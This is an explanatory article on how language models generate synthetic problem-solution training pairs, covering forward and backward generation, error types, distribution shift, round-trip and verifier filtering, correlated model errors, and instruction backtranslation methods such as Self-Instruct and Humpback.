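# Synthetic problem-solution pairs written by language models: how faithful they are and where they go wrong

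## What a problem-solution pair should teach and how it can go wrong

Language models learn to solve problems largely from worked examples. A problem-solution pair is a worked example made up of a task statement and a response that training treats as correct. The pair may be an arithmetic question and a short calculation, or a software bug report and a patch.

People used to write most of these pairs, but that is slow and expensive, and for many kinds of task few human-written pairs exist. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, started with 91 textbook problems in dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to expand these into about 113,000 training examples. The practice is now common. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes synthetic data as a major way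 to extend training beyond hand-curated collections, and NVIDIA reports in a model card for one of its language models that it generated questions and answers from passages of long documents.

Nobody reads most of these pairs before training. Some are wrong, and even a collection of correct pairs can be a poor sample of the problems the trained model will be given.

### Two directions

Forward generation means writing the problem first and then a solution. A model asked for an arithmetic exercise might write, "Mia buys 5 packs of 3 pencils and gives 2 pencils away. How many pencils does she have left?" A second request, to the same model or another, then produces the solution, 5 × 3 − 2 = 13.

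Backward generation starts from the solution. The pipeline takes the calculation 5 × 3 − 2 = 13 and asks a model for a story that this calculation solves. Ideally, the model writes the same story about Mia.

Both directions can produce the same pair, but they risk errors at different steps. In the forward direction, the model may solve the problem incorrectly, for example by calculating 5 × (3 − 2) and answering 5. In the backward direction, a program has already evaluated the calculation, but the model may write a story that doesn't match it. If the model has Mia give away 2 packs, for example, the answer to the story is 9.

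Zhou and colleagues generated pairs in both directions and describe a trade-off. Errors in their forward pairs included wrong solutions and problems that made no sense. The backward pairs were more reliable but less varied, because each inherited its mathematical structure from one of the 91 seeds. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) points out that forward generation also limits how hard the problems can be. If the same model writes and solves them, the correct pairs can't be harder than what that model can already solve.

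### The intended mapping

The trained model is supposed to learn the intended mapping, p*(y|x), which gives a probability distribution over correct solutions y for each problem x. For the problem about Mia's pencils, all the probability is on 13, while for a programming task it is spread over many correct programs.

A forward pipeline draws a problem from some distribution q(x) and then a solution from q(y|x), so a given pair turns up with probability q(x)q(y|x). Such pairs are faithful to the extent that q(y|x) resembles p*(y|x). A backward pipeline draws the solution first, and its pairs turn up with probability q(y)q(x|y). The trained model still has to go from x to y, however, so what counts is the relation from problems to solutions that the finished pairs imply. Bayes' rule gives it:

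q(y|x) = q(y)q(x|y) / Σ q(y′)q(x|y′)

The sum runs over all starting solutions y′. For a fixed problem x, it is the same for every y, so q(y|x) is proportional to q(y)q(x|y), which does not contain p*.

As a made-up example, suppose the pool of starting solutions contains two calculations, 5 × 3 − 2 = 13 and (5 − 2) × 3 = 9. Given the first, the model writes exactly the same story about Mia half the time and other sound stories the rest of the time. Given the second, it should write that Mia gives away 2 packs, but one time in ten it mistakenly writes "2 pencils", which produces the original story with 9 as its answer.

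When the pool holds 500 copies of each calculation, Mia's story appears 250 times with the answer 13 and 50 times with the answer 9, so 83 percent of its appearances are right. If the pool instead holds 100 copies of the first calculation and 900 of the second, the story appears 50 times with 13 and 90 times with 9, so only 36 percent are right. The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so the wrong answer becomes the majority only because the pool is unrepresentative.

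If the model writing the pairs never made mistakes, every solution would be correct regardless of the pool. The pool would only determine which problems appear, how often they appear, and, when a problem has several correct solutions, which of them appear most often in the training data.

### Pair errors

A pair error is a fault in one pair. It takes four main forms.

- Wrong solution: the story is sound, but the response reads 5 × 3 + 2 = 17.
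- Ill-posed problem: "Mia buys 5 packs of pencils and gives 2 pencils away. How many does she have left?" Without the pack size there is no single correct answer.
- Mismatch: Mia gives away 2 packs, and the solution is still 5 × 3 − 2 = 13. Each half would be fine with a different partner.
- Problem that gives its solution away: "Mia buys 5 packs of 3 pencils, gives 2 pencils away and keeps 13. How many does she have left?" The answer is correct, and a model can get it by copying.

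Ill-posed problems deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because a careful solution cannot repair them. Conditions may be missing or ambiguous, as with the packs, or contradict each other. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a whole number x that is even and also equal to 2k + 1. They had experts label 2,147 maths questions written by language models, and the experts rejected 848. Of these, 300 contained contradictions, 115 lacked necessary information, and 143 contained stray instructions or their own answers. The rest broke a basic mathematical rule or had faulty language. The 40 percent rejection rate overstates how often such questions are flawed, because the team deliberately chose suspicious ones for labelling. They estimated that less than 30 percent were flawed before that selection.

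### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of generated problems and the mix the model will be given in use. It can occur even if every pair is correct. Drift is the broader term for any departure from the intended mapping, whether it comes from pair errors or distribution shift.

Correct problem-solution pairs can differ greatly depending on how they are generated. In a clear example that predates the current language models, *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) trained neural networks to integrate functions, using pairs generated in different ways. The forward method wrote random functions and had a computer algebra system integrate them, discarding those it could not integrate. The backward method wrote a random function, differentiated it, and used the derivative as the problem and the original function as the solution. Differentiation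 is mechanical, so the backward pairs are correct too. Forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their solutions 50, while backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their solutions 21.

Each network did well on new problems from its own generator and badly on the other's. The forward-trained network solved 96.2 percent of forward test problems and 17.2 percent of backward ones. The backward-trained network solved 99.7 percent of backward problems and 27.5 percent of forward ones, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). A problem counted as solved if any of the network's 50 best candidates was right. Lample and Charton explain that the backward-trained network had learned that integration tends to shorten an expression, which is true of backward pairs but not in general. Adding training pairs from a third method, based on integration by parts, raised the backward-trained network's score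 on forward problems to 56.1 percent.

For some problems, no fast generator can avoid the shift. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, studied NP-hard yes-or-no problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. They proved that any fast generator of labelled examples samples from an easier sub-problem, provided that NP ≠ coNP, a standard assumption in complexity theory. Intuitively, anyone who knows the generator's random choices can replay them to confirm a label quickly, whether it is "yes" or "no", but the full problem has no such quick check for every label. They also trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always contain those of another. The networks averaged 94.2 percent on test problems from the training generator but did clearly worse on problems labelled by an exact solver, a failure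 that testing only on the generator's own problems would have hidden.

### Checks, and what gets past them

Most pipelines filter their pairs before training. A round-trip check converts a generated item back into the form it came from and keeps the pair only if the result matches the original. For a backward pair, a model solves Mia's story without seeing the calculation, and the pair is kept if the answer is 13. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version for reading questions. One model picks an answer from a passage, a second writes a question for it, and a third must recover the answer from the question and the passage.

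A majority vote needs no original to compare with. The pipeline samples many solutions to the same problem and takes the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although only a model produced it. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a solution is correct, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics. Even an exact verifier checks only the input it is given, so a calculator can confirm that 5 × 3 − 2 = 13 without checking the story about Mia.

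Three numbers determine what a filter achieves. Let a be the share of pairs that are valid before filtering, s the pass rate of valid pairs and e the pass rate of invalid ones. Then the share of valid pairs among those that the filter keeps is

as / (as + (1 − a)e)

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantities, under other names, to analyse filters. A perfect filter has s = 1 and e = 0. If s and e are equal, the valid share stays at a and the filter only discards data. With a = 0.9, s = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the valid share rises from 90 to 99.4 percent. With a = 0.5, which is plausible for hard problems, the same filter raises it from 50 to 95 percent.

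Everything hangs on e, and e is hard to keep low when the checker is itself a language model. An invalid pair passes a comparison of answers when the checker makes the same mistake as the generator. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For error rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent errors coincide 0.5 percent of the time. If the better model errs only where the other does, the figure is 5 percent.

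The same arithmetic applies to pairs. Suppose the generator gets 10 percent of its solutions wrong, the checker gets 5 percent wrong, and whenever both are wrong they give the same answer. If their errors are independent, e is 5 percent and 0.6 percent of the kept pairs are wrong. If the checker still gets 5 percent wrong but errs only where the generator did, e is 50 percent and 5.3 percent of the kept pairs are wrong.

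Real models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 for the best single model. Multiple choice probably exaggerates this pattern, because it offers few wrong answers and some are designed to be tempting. But counts published by Shen and colleagues show the same pattern in a task much closer to filtering. Of their 848 flawed questions, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 and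 Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. If their errors were independent, about 27 questions would have been accepted by both. Both accepted 95, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.55.

Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Using a checker from another developer also helps less than one might hope. In one setup, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

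The resulting pair is consistent but wrong, and it passes because the same error appears on both sides of the comparison. Problems that give away their solutions are the easiest to solve again, so a round-trip check passes nearly all of them. It is therefore better to treat e as an average over error types, some of which a given check rarely catches.

A filter can also cause distribution shift, because a checker is most likely to misjudge and discard problems that are hard but valid. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) analyzes this effect formally for linear regression, where verification changes the spread of the accepted inputs as well as their error rate. The size of the shift in practice seems to depend on the filter. Shen and colleagues compared the mix of subjects and difficulty levels before and after filtering and found only minor changes.

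### Where a wrong pair enters training

Developers use pairs in two main ways, often one after the other, as in the recipe of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the solutions. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the written solution more probable given the problem and the words before it. If a solution is wrong, the model is therefore trained to imitate its faulty reasoning as well. An ill-posed problem with a confident solution gives the model an example of inventing the missing condition, and a problem that gives away its answer provides an example of copying.

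Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses less of the pair. The model writes several attempts at the problem, and each earns a reward if it passes a verifier or matches the reference answer. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, describes fine-tuning on problems with verified reasoning and code, and reinforcement learning on problems with only a reference value for the result. In reinforcement learning, a wrong pair affects training through the reward. Suppose the reference answer to Mia's problem is wrongly given as 9, and six of eight attempts give the correct answer, 13, while two give 9. Zhou and colleagues give 0.2 for code that runs and a further 0.8 for a matching answer, then score each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. If all eight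 programs run, the two wrong attempts score about +1.7 and the six right ones about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards 9.

If none of the eight attempts had answered 9, all would have earned the same reward, and the pair would have had no effect beyond wasting computation. A wrong reference does damage when the model already tends to make the same mistake, and a similar model acting as checker is most likely to miss those mistakes. Zhou and colleagues were more careful with the reinforcement learning stage, drawing its roughly 8,100 pairs only from backward generation and the textbook seeds. They used the 70,000 forward pairs, which had no guarantee of correctness, only for fine-tuning.

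## Reading questions kept only if a second model recovers the answer

The round-trip check grew out of machine translation, where researchers were already writing problems to fit existing solutions.

### Back-translation

A system that translates English into German learns from pairs of sentences, with the English sentence as the problem and the German one as the solution. German text is plentiful, but little of it comes with a human translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) therefore used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million German sentences. Each machine-written English sentence became a problem, with the original German as its solution. Later researchers used this method, called backward generation, to produce instructions for language models.

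Adding these pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones raised the BLEU score on a 2015 news test from 23.6 to 26.5. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the team paired German sentences with a placeholder instead of English, the score reached only 24.6.

The German-to-English system's mistakes appeared only in the inputs of the training pairs. The outputs, which the new system learned to produce, were German sentences written by people. If the team had instead machine-translated English text into German and trained on that, the new system would have learned to imitate the old one's errors. Sennrich and colleagues expected their arrangement to tolerate noise better for this reason, and one of their comparisons supports this. They back-translated the same German text in three ways, with quality ranging from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German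 systems trained on the results differed by only 0.6 points, scoring between 26.0 and 26.6.

Some noise in the pairs even helped. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) compared ways of writing the English side of 24 million pairs. Searching for the most probable translation gave an average of 31.8 BLEU over five test sets, against 31.0 without back-translation. Sampling at random from the system's probabilities gave 33.5, although the translations were less faithful. One began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the German. Deleting, blanking out and shuffling words in the most probable translations worked about as well as sampling. The paper attributes this to the most probable translations being too uniform to represent real English. On this account, distribution shift did more harm than errors in the pairs, except where human translations were scarce.

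A small error matters more in a question than in a translation. A stray "Mr President" leaves most of the German sentence correct as a translation, but one wrong date in a question can make the whole answer wrong.

### From a passage to a checked question

Alberti and colleagues name back-translation as an inspiration for their method, which adds a check. Their examples consist of a passage c, a question q and an answer a, which is a span of words copied from the passage. Three models work in sequence, here on a sentence about Boston playing in the first modern World Series in 1903:

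1. The first model, p(a|c), picks a likely answer from the passage: "1903".
2. The second, p(q|c, a), writes a question for it: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third, p(a|c, q), sees the passage and the question but not the chosen answer, and gives its own answer, a′.
4. The pipeline keeps the triple (c, q, a) if a′ matches a.

All three models are versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, fine-tuned on questions with human-labelled answers. The first and third both select spans. The first works without a question, so a passage contains many acceptable answers, and the model has to score the start and end of a span together or it might join the start of one answer to the end of another. The third model has a question to narrow the choice and scores the two ends separately.

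The team trained one set of three models on SQuAD2, whose questions people wrote while looking at Wikipedia passages, and another on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. Each set generated one question for each of 8 million passages. The filter kept 2.4 million questions (30 percent) from the first set and 3.2 million (40 percent) from the second. The team then added unanswerable questions by moving questions to a different part of the same Wikipedia page, which brought the totals to 3 and 4 million.

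Training a BERT model on the synthetic questions before the human-labelled ones improved its accuracy. On SQuAD2 development questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 78.7 percent to 80.1 percent with the SQuAD-style synthetic questions, and to 81.2 percent with both kinds. In a larger run, which used a better BERT model and 50 million filtered questions from a stronger question-writing model, the share rose from 82.6 to 85.1 percent. The gain on short answers in Natural Questions was smaller, from 52.1 to 53.9 F1, a score that combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions it gets right.

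Those figures all include the effect of the filter. Alberti and colleagues show its separate effect only in learning curves, where models trained on filtered questions did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports a similar comparison, in which filtering improved exact match by 7.2 points when a model both chose the answers and wrote the questions.

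The results were much worse when Alberti and colleagues checked triples by hand. They found that 39 percent of 46 kept triples were correct, as were 16 percent of 44 discarded ones. If these samples are representative, about 24 percent of the questions were valid before filtering, and the filter discarded 43 percent of the valid questions and kept 28 percent of the invalid ones. These are rough estimates from 90 triples, but they suggest that the filter was weak.

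Most of the kept pairs were therefore wrong, but training on them still improved the model. The order of training probably matters, because the model was trained on the human-labelled questions last, which could correct errors it had learned from the synthetic ones.

### What agreement establishes

When the answers agree, a model can get the chosen answer from the question and the passage. Filtering on agreement removes many questions that the passage doesn't answer, and many that a different span answers. But agreement doesn't show that anyone would naturally ask the question, that answering it takes any reasoning, or that it has only one answer.

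*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives machine-written examples of the last problem. The passage is about the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*. Derek Jacobi brought the character back in the 2007 episode "Utopia", and John Simm took over the role during the same story. For the answer "Derek Jacobi", one model wrote, "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?", but John Simm is an equally good answer. Another model wrote, "Who was the first actor to play the Master?" The correct answer is Roger Delgado, who played him in 1971, but the passage doesn't mention him. A checker that reads only the passage would probably also answer Derek Jacobi, so the pair would pass the check even though it is wrong.

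If questions have two equally good answers and the checker picks one at random, the filter discards half of those questions. Training on the rest treats the second good answer as a mistake. Alternative answers are common enough to matter when a model can search many documents. In *A²Search* (2025), four models judged whether retrieved evidence supported candidate answers. At least three of the four accepted 19,529 candidates, 9.4 percent of the total. Human annotators agreed that 96 percent of a sample of these were valid alternatives.

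### Why easy questions survive

A model could also have used the World Series sentence to write the question "In what year did Boston participate in the first modern World Series?" This question copies the passage almost word for word, so a model can answer it by matching words. The question about the Red Sox at least requires knowing that they are the Boston team. A checker will fail more often on questions that need such a step, and each failure removes a valid question. Suppose half of the valid questions are hard, and the checker answers 95 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. Only 34 percent of the valid questions left after filtering are hard.

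*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* describes how the filter discarded questions with good answers, even when people had chosen those answers. Writing two questions for each answer and filtering them separately gained about one point. This keeps more of the answers, but it probably helps less with hard questions, because the easier of the two is more likely to pass.

The 2021 paper with the *Doctor Who* questions allows a more direct measurement, because its test sets include questions that people wrote to fool a model. The generator was meant to imitate such questions, and the filter kept a question only if six question-answering models all gave the original answer. Relabelling, the alternative, kept the original answer if at least five models agreed with it. Otherwise it substituted an answer that at least two models shared, or dropped the question if there was none.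 The table gives the F1 scores of a model trained only on the resulting questions. These F1 scores are of a different kind, and give partial credit for answers that share words with the reference.

| Training questions | Number | Ordinary test questions (SQuAD) | Written to fool BiDAF, an older model | Written to fool BERT | Written to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 566,730 | 82.6 | 59.3 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
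| Filtered | 250,188 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 54.6 | 40.3 |
| Relabelled | 528,694 | 87.0 | 67.9 | 57.6 | 44.6 |

Filtering helped on every test, including the hardest, even though it removed more than half of the questions. Removing wrong pairs evidently helped more than losing hard ones hurt. Relabelling did better still, by 0.8 points on ordinary questions and 4.3 on those written to fool RoBERTa. We would expect this if the filter had been discarding hard questions that could have been useful with the right answer, but part of the gain may come from having twice as many questions.

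The generator also contributes to the problem. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* checked 30 questions from each of six generators by hand and found that when a generator attempted a complex question, the result often no longer fit the intended answer. Hard questions are therefore more likely to be faulty before any filtering, and a filter can't easily tell a faulty question from one that is merely difficult.

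### Recent versions

Later pipelines often use a checker that is less independent of the generator. *Promptagator* (2022) adapted the filter to search engines, keeping a question only if a retrieval model found its source passage among the top results. The retrieval model had been trained on the same unfiltered questions it was checking, yet the filter improved the final system considerably. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote questions and answers, then checked them by answering the questions again. If GPT-4 misreads a passage the same way both times, the error will pass that check.

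*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model to both write and answer questions. The model receives an answer, searches for related documents and writes a question. Simple rules reject questions that contain their own answer. The model then has to answer the remaining questions from the documents it found, mixed with some unrelated ones. To encourage difficult questions, a separate step has the model try to answer without being given the documents, and the reward for a question rises the more often the model fails.

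In *S³-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) used answer agreement to filter questions meant to require several documents. They took the 10,000 training questions on which their model did worst or was most erratic, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the same documents. Gemini answered each new question twice, once from the correct documents and once from 40 documents found by keyword search. The researchers kept the question if the two answers shared enough words.

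Adding these questions to the training data improved exact match from 31.7 to 34.5 percent on the benchmark the model had trained on. On three others, it rose from 35.8 to 45.5, from 47.5 to 51.9 and from 44.1 to 48.3 percent. In the training curves, the model did worse when the team skipped the filter. It made no progress when it trained only on the filtered synthetic questions, so the gains depended on mixing these questions with the original data.

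This filter may keep questions that Gemini couldn't answer. The prompt tells Gemini to reply "Answer not found in documents" when it can't find an answer. If Gemini gives that reply both times, the answers match, and the question passes unless another step removes it.

Agreement also doesn't show whether a question needs several documents. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *SearchMaster* that a model may browse many documents and still write a question that one of them answers. They therefore make the model build a chain of facts that leads from one document to the next, then write a question that needs the whole chain. Separately, to account for difficulty, they have the model attempt each question eight times with a search tool. If it sometimes gets the question right, the reward for writing that question depends on the fewest different searches in any successful attempt, because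 one quick success shows that a shortcut exists.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, drop the requirement that the answers agree. A model reads a web page and writes a question with a reference answer, then answers the question eight times without the page. If p is the share of answers that match the reference, the reward for writing the question is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when four of the eight answers match, 0.37 when seven match, and 0.04 when all or none do. Questions that the model always gets right, which a round-trip filter would favour, therefore get almost no reward. But a question can also get the full reward because it has two good answers and the model alternates between them, or because its reference answer is wrong and the model makes the same mistake half the time. Rules remove malformed pairs and answers that a program can't compare, but they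 don't catch either of these problems.

The method nevertheless raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, from 33.3 to 43.1 over eleven benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. A similar method that used a curated collection of documents instead of the open web reached 41.8. With an even smaller model, the curated collection scored higher than the web pages, 25.2 to 24.5, and Li and colleagues suggest that small models handle noisy web text less well.

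## Instructions invented by a model and instructions written for existing text

In general instruction following, the problem is an instruction, sometimes with an input such as a text to summarise, and the solution is the response. A program can compare short answers to a reading question, but this doesn't work for an instruction like "write a thank-you note to my landlord", which has many good responses that may hardly share a word. Pipelines for this kind of data therefore need a way to judge whether a response suits its instruction, which is a much vaguer criterion than whether two short answers match.

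### Self-Instruct writes the instruction first

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write the rest. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so each prompt gave it examples to continue. The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-3 reads eight existing instructions, six written by people and two from earlier rounds, and adds new ones.
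2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible outputs.
3. For most tasks, it writes an input (if the task needs one) and then the output. For classification tasks, it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input for each.
4. Simple rules remove instructions that closely resemble existing ones or mention things like images. They also remove examples that are malformed, duplicated or contradictory, such as two with the same input and different outputs.

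For classification tasks, the otherwise forward pipeline works backward, starting with the label and then generating an input to match it. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first, they tended to share one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, it wrote mostly correct sentences. Starting with the label corrects this imbalance, but GPT-3 may then write a correct sentence for the label "incorrect".

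The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. None of the rules tests whether an output is right, so one of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input suitable for the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output a correct and acceptable response? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

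GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. The first two rows imply that the instruction and input were both sound in 71 to 79 percent of the examples. Roughly a quarter to a third of those examples still had wrong outputs.

Training on these pairs still improved GPT-3 substantially. On 119 unseen language tasks, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, trained by OpenAI on human-written data, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. A pair with a wrong answer can still teach a model to attempt the task and then stop, and Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct.

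A follow-up experiment suggests how much the wrong outputs hurt training. The team kept the instructions and inputs but had a better OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write new outputs. GPT-3 trained on the new pairs did 10 percent better in human ratings than GPT-3 trained on the originals. Adding more of the original pairs, by contrast, brought little improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions. Some of the 10 percent may come from a more helpful style, since the better model probably also improved outputs that were already correct.

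### Writing instructions for existing text

In the backward direction, a pipeline gives a model a human-written text and asks it to write an instruction that the text would answer. As in back-translation, the model writes only the input of the resulting pair.

In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) generated instructions for 10,000 web pages and 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They showed each text to text-davinci-003 and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" They added a length request to some instructions, based on the length of the text. Crowdworkers judged 97 of 100 instructions relevant to their texts.

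Köksal and colleagues compare this with the 54 percent for Self-Instruct, but relevance is much easier to achieve than correctness. In one of their own examples, the text describes the second round of African qualifying for the 2006 football World Cup, and the instruction is "Explain the 2006 FIFA World Cup qualification process." The instruction is relevant to the text, but the text doesn't fully answer it because it leaves out every other continent.

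A few months later, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, added a selection step. They called their model Humpback and built it from LLaMA, a Meta model, as follows:

1. They took 3,200 human-written pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, as seed examples.
2. They trained one copy of LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, so that it predicted the instruction from the response. This backward model wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from web pages.
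3. They trained another copy on the seed examples in the usual direction and had it score each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. The best-scoring pairs and the seed examples trained a better model, which scored all the pairs again. The final model trained on this second selection.

The second selection contained 41,821 pairs, or 8 percent of the total.

The team measured how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's responses to those of text-davinci-003. This win rate didn't improve as they added more unselected pairs. When they left out the seed examples and trained only on unselected pairs, it stayed flat or fell. It rose steadily as they added selected pairs.

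LongForm's pairs had helped without any scoring. Adding them to a set of existing language tasks raised LLaMA's long-writing score on METEOR, another measure of overlap with reference texts, from 13.6 to 19.9. They may have helped because the LongForm team started from better material, using only web pages that Reddit users had upvoted and an instruction writer that was already good at following instructions. METEOR may also favor this method more than GPT-4 does, because it gives higher scores to writing that resembles the human reference.

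Humpback's selection was far from precise. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs, rating a fifth of them high quality, and compared these labels with three models' selections. The middle column below is calculated from the published figures in the other two.

| Scoring model | Good pairs kept | Poor pairs kept | Good pairs among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 9% | 3% | 44% |
| Second round | 44% | 10% | 52% |
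| GPT-4, for comparison | 92% | 3% | 88% |

The second round found many more of the good pairs, but almost half of the pairs it kept were still poor. The team also trained models on 100 pairs from each selection. The models' win rates were 35.7, 37.7 and 41.0 percent, in the order of the table. The standard errors were about 3 points, so the differences are too small to show much about the value of better selection.

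The complete method nevertheless worked well by the standards of 2023. The largest model built from the original LLaMA had a win rate of 83.7 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for Guanaco, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from Open Assistant.

### How instructions and texts fail to fit

Backward pairs typically go wrong in one of three ways, and the LongForm and Humpback papers contain examples of each.

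Some instructions are too vague for the text they are paired with. In LongForm, text-davinci-003 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food" for a post by someone who loves pizza rolls dipped in ranch dressing and expects to die before 30 as a result. A model should spread its probability over a vast number of responses to this instruction, but the pair gives one eccentric response as the target. Since nothing in the instruction points to pizza rolls, a model trained on the pair learns to make up personal details.

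In other pairs, the text contains material that the instruction didn't ask for. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. The instruction asks when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it recorded there. The page answers both, but only after a line of website navigation and congratulations to a conductor on an award. Köksal and colleagues find the same fault in pairs based on detailed texts such as news articles, and warn that it can teach a model to answer simple questions at length.

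The third problem is text that doesn't read like an assistant's reply. One of Humpback's passages is an advertisement by a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching for its programmes. The backward model wrote an instruction in which the company's owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The advertisement could serve as those materials, but it isn't advice about what to put in them.

Humpback's scoring prompt penalises all of these faults. Promotional text and personal experience of the kind found on forums get 1 point. A complete and helpful answer that reads like a blog post gets 3, so keeping only the top scores excludes it for its style alone. But the scale has no criterion for whether the text is true, so a well-organised page can score 5 even if its human author made a false claim.

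Li and colleagues also labelled the style of each training example. Seed examples carried the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant", and web pairs carried "Answer with knowledge from web search". A model trained with these labels and given both at test time had a win rate of 66.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for one trained and tested without them. The labels let the model learn that the two kinds of response belong to different situations, but they don't repair the pairs themselves.

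### Rewriting the response

Nguyen and colleagues tried to repair the text. They repeated Humpback's steps with Llama 2, a newer Meta model, and with passages from Dolma, an open collection of web text. They then gave each instruction and its text to Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta had trained as an assistant, and asked for a direct answer without extraneous information. They told the model to copy from the text where possible and to try not to add facts.

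The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge, for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Training pairs | 7B model, 12,800 pairs | 70B model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 65.1% | 78.5% |
| Filtered web pairs | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Rewritten web pairs, no filter | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Filtered and rewritten web pairs | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting all the pairs helped more than selecting the best ones. This makes sense if most of the discarded texts had useful content in the wrong form. But the size of the benefit depends on the benchmark version and the judge. On a later version of the benchmark, with a stronger opponent and a correction for length, the three 70B models trained on web pairs scored 16.7, 17.4 and 16.7 percent, in the order of the table. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, they scored 17.7, 21.5 and 19.1 percent.

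The rewriting model might have been ignoring the web text and answering from memory. To test this, the team had Llama-2-70B-chat answer 25,600 of the instructions without seeing the texts. A model trained on these answers had a win rate of 87.6 percent, against 90.2 for one trained on rewritten texts. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and win rates were corrected for length, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. Comparing the responses directly gives clearer evidence that the texts mattered. Two samples of answers from memory scored 0.96 out of 1 on MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, while answers from memory compared with rewritten texts scored 0.34.

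In the orchestra example, the response rewritten from the web page kept the page's date for the tour, November 1990, and both recordings listed there. Without the page, Llama-2-70B-chat dated the tour to 1971 and described different recordings. The rewrite also kept the congratulations to the conductor, despite the prompt's instruction to leave out extraneous information.

Other rewrites strayed from their sources. One web text, which answers the question "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?", mixes reported figures with somebody's memories. The rewrite kept a few of the figures and left out many. It also added a claim that ridership is low because the trains mainly serve downtown and nearby neighbourhoods. That claim isn't in the source, which in fact mentions expansions to Mountain View and to the south and east of the city. The rewrite also presented one rider's impression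 that the trains crawl through downtown as fact.

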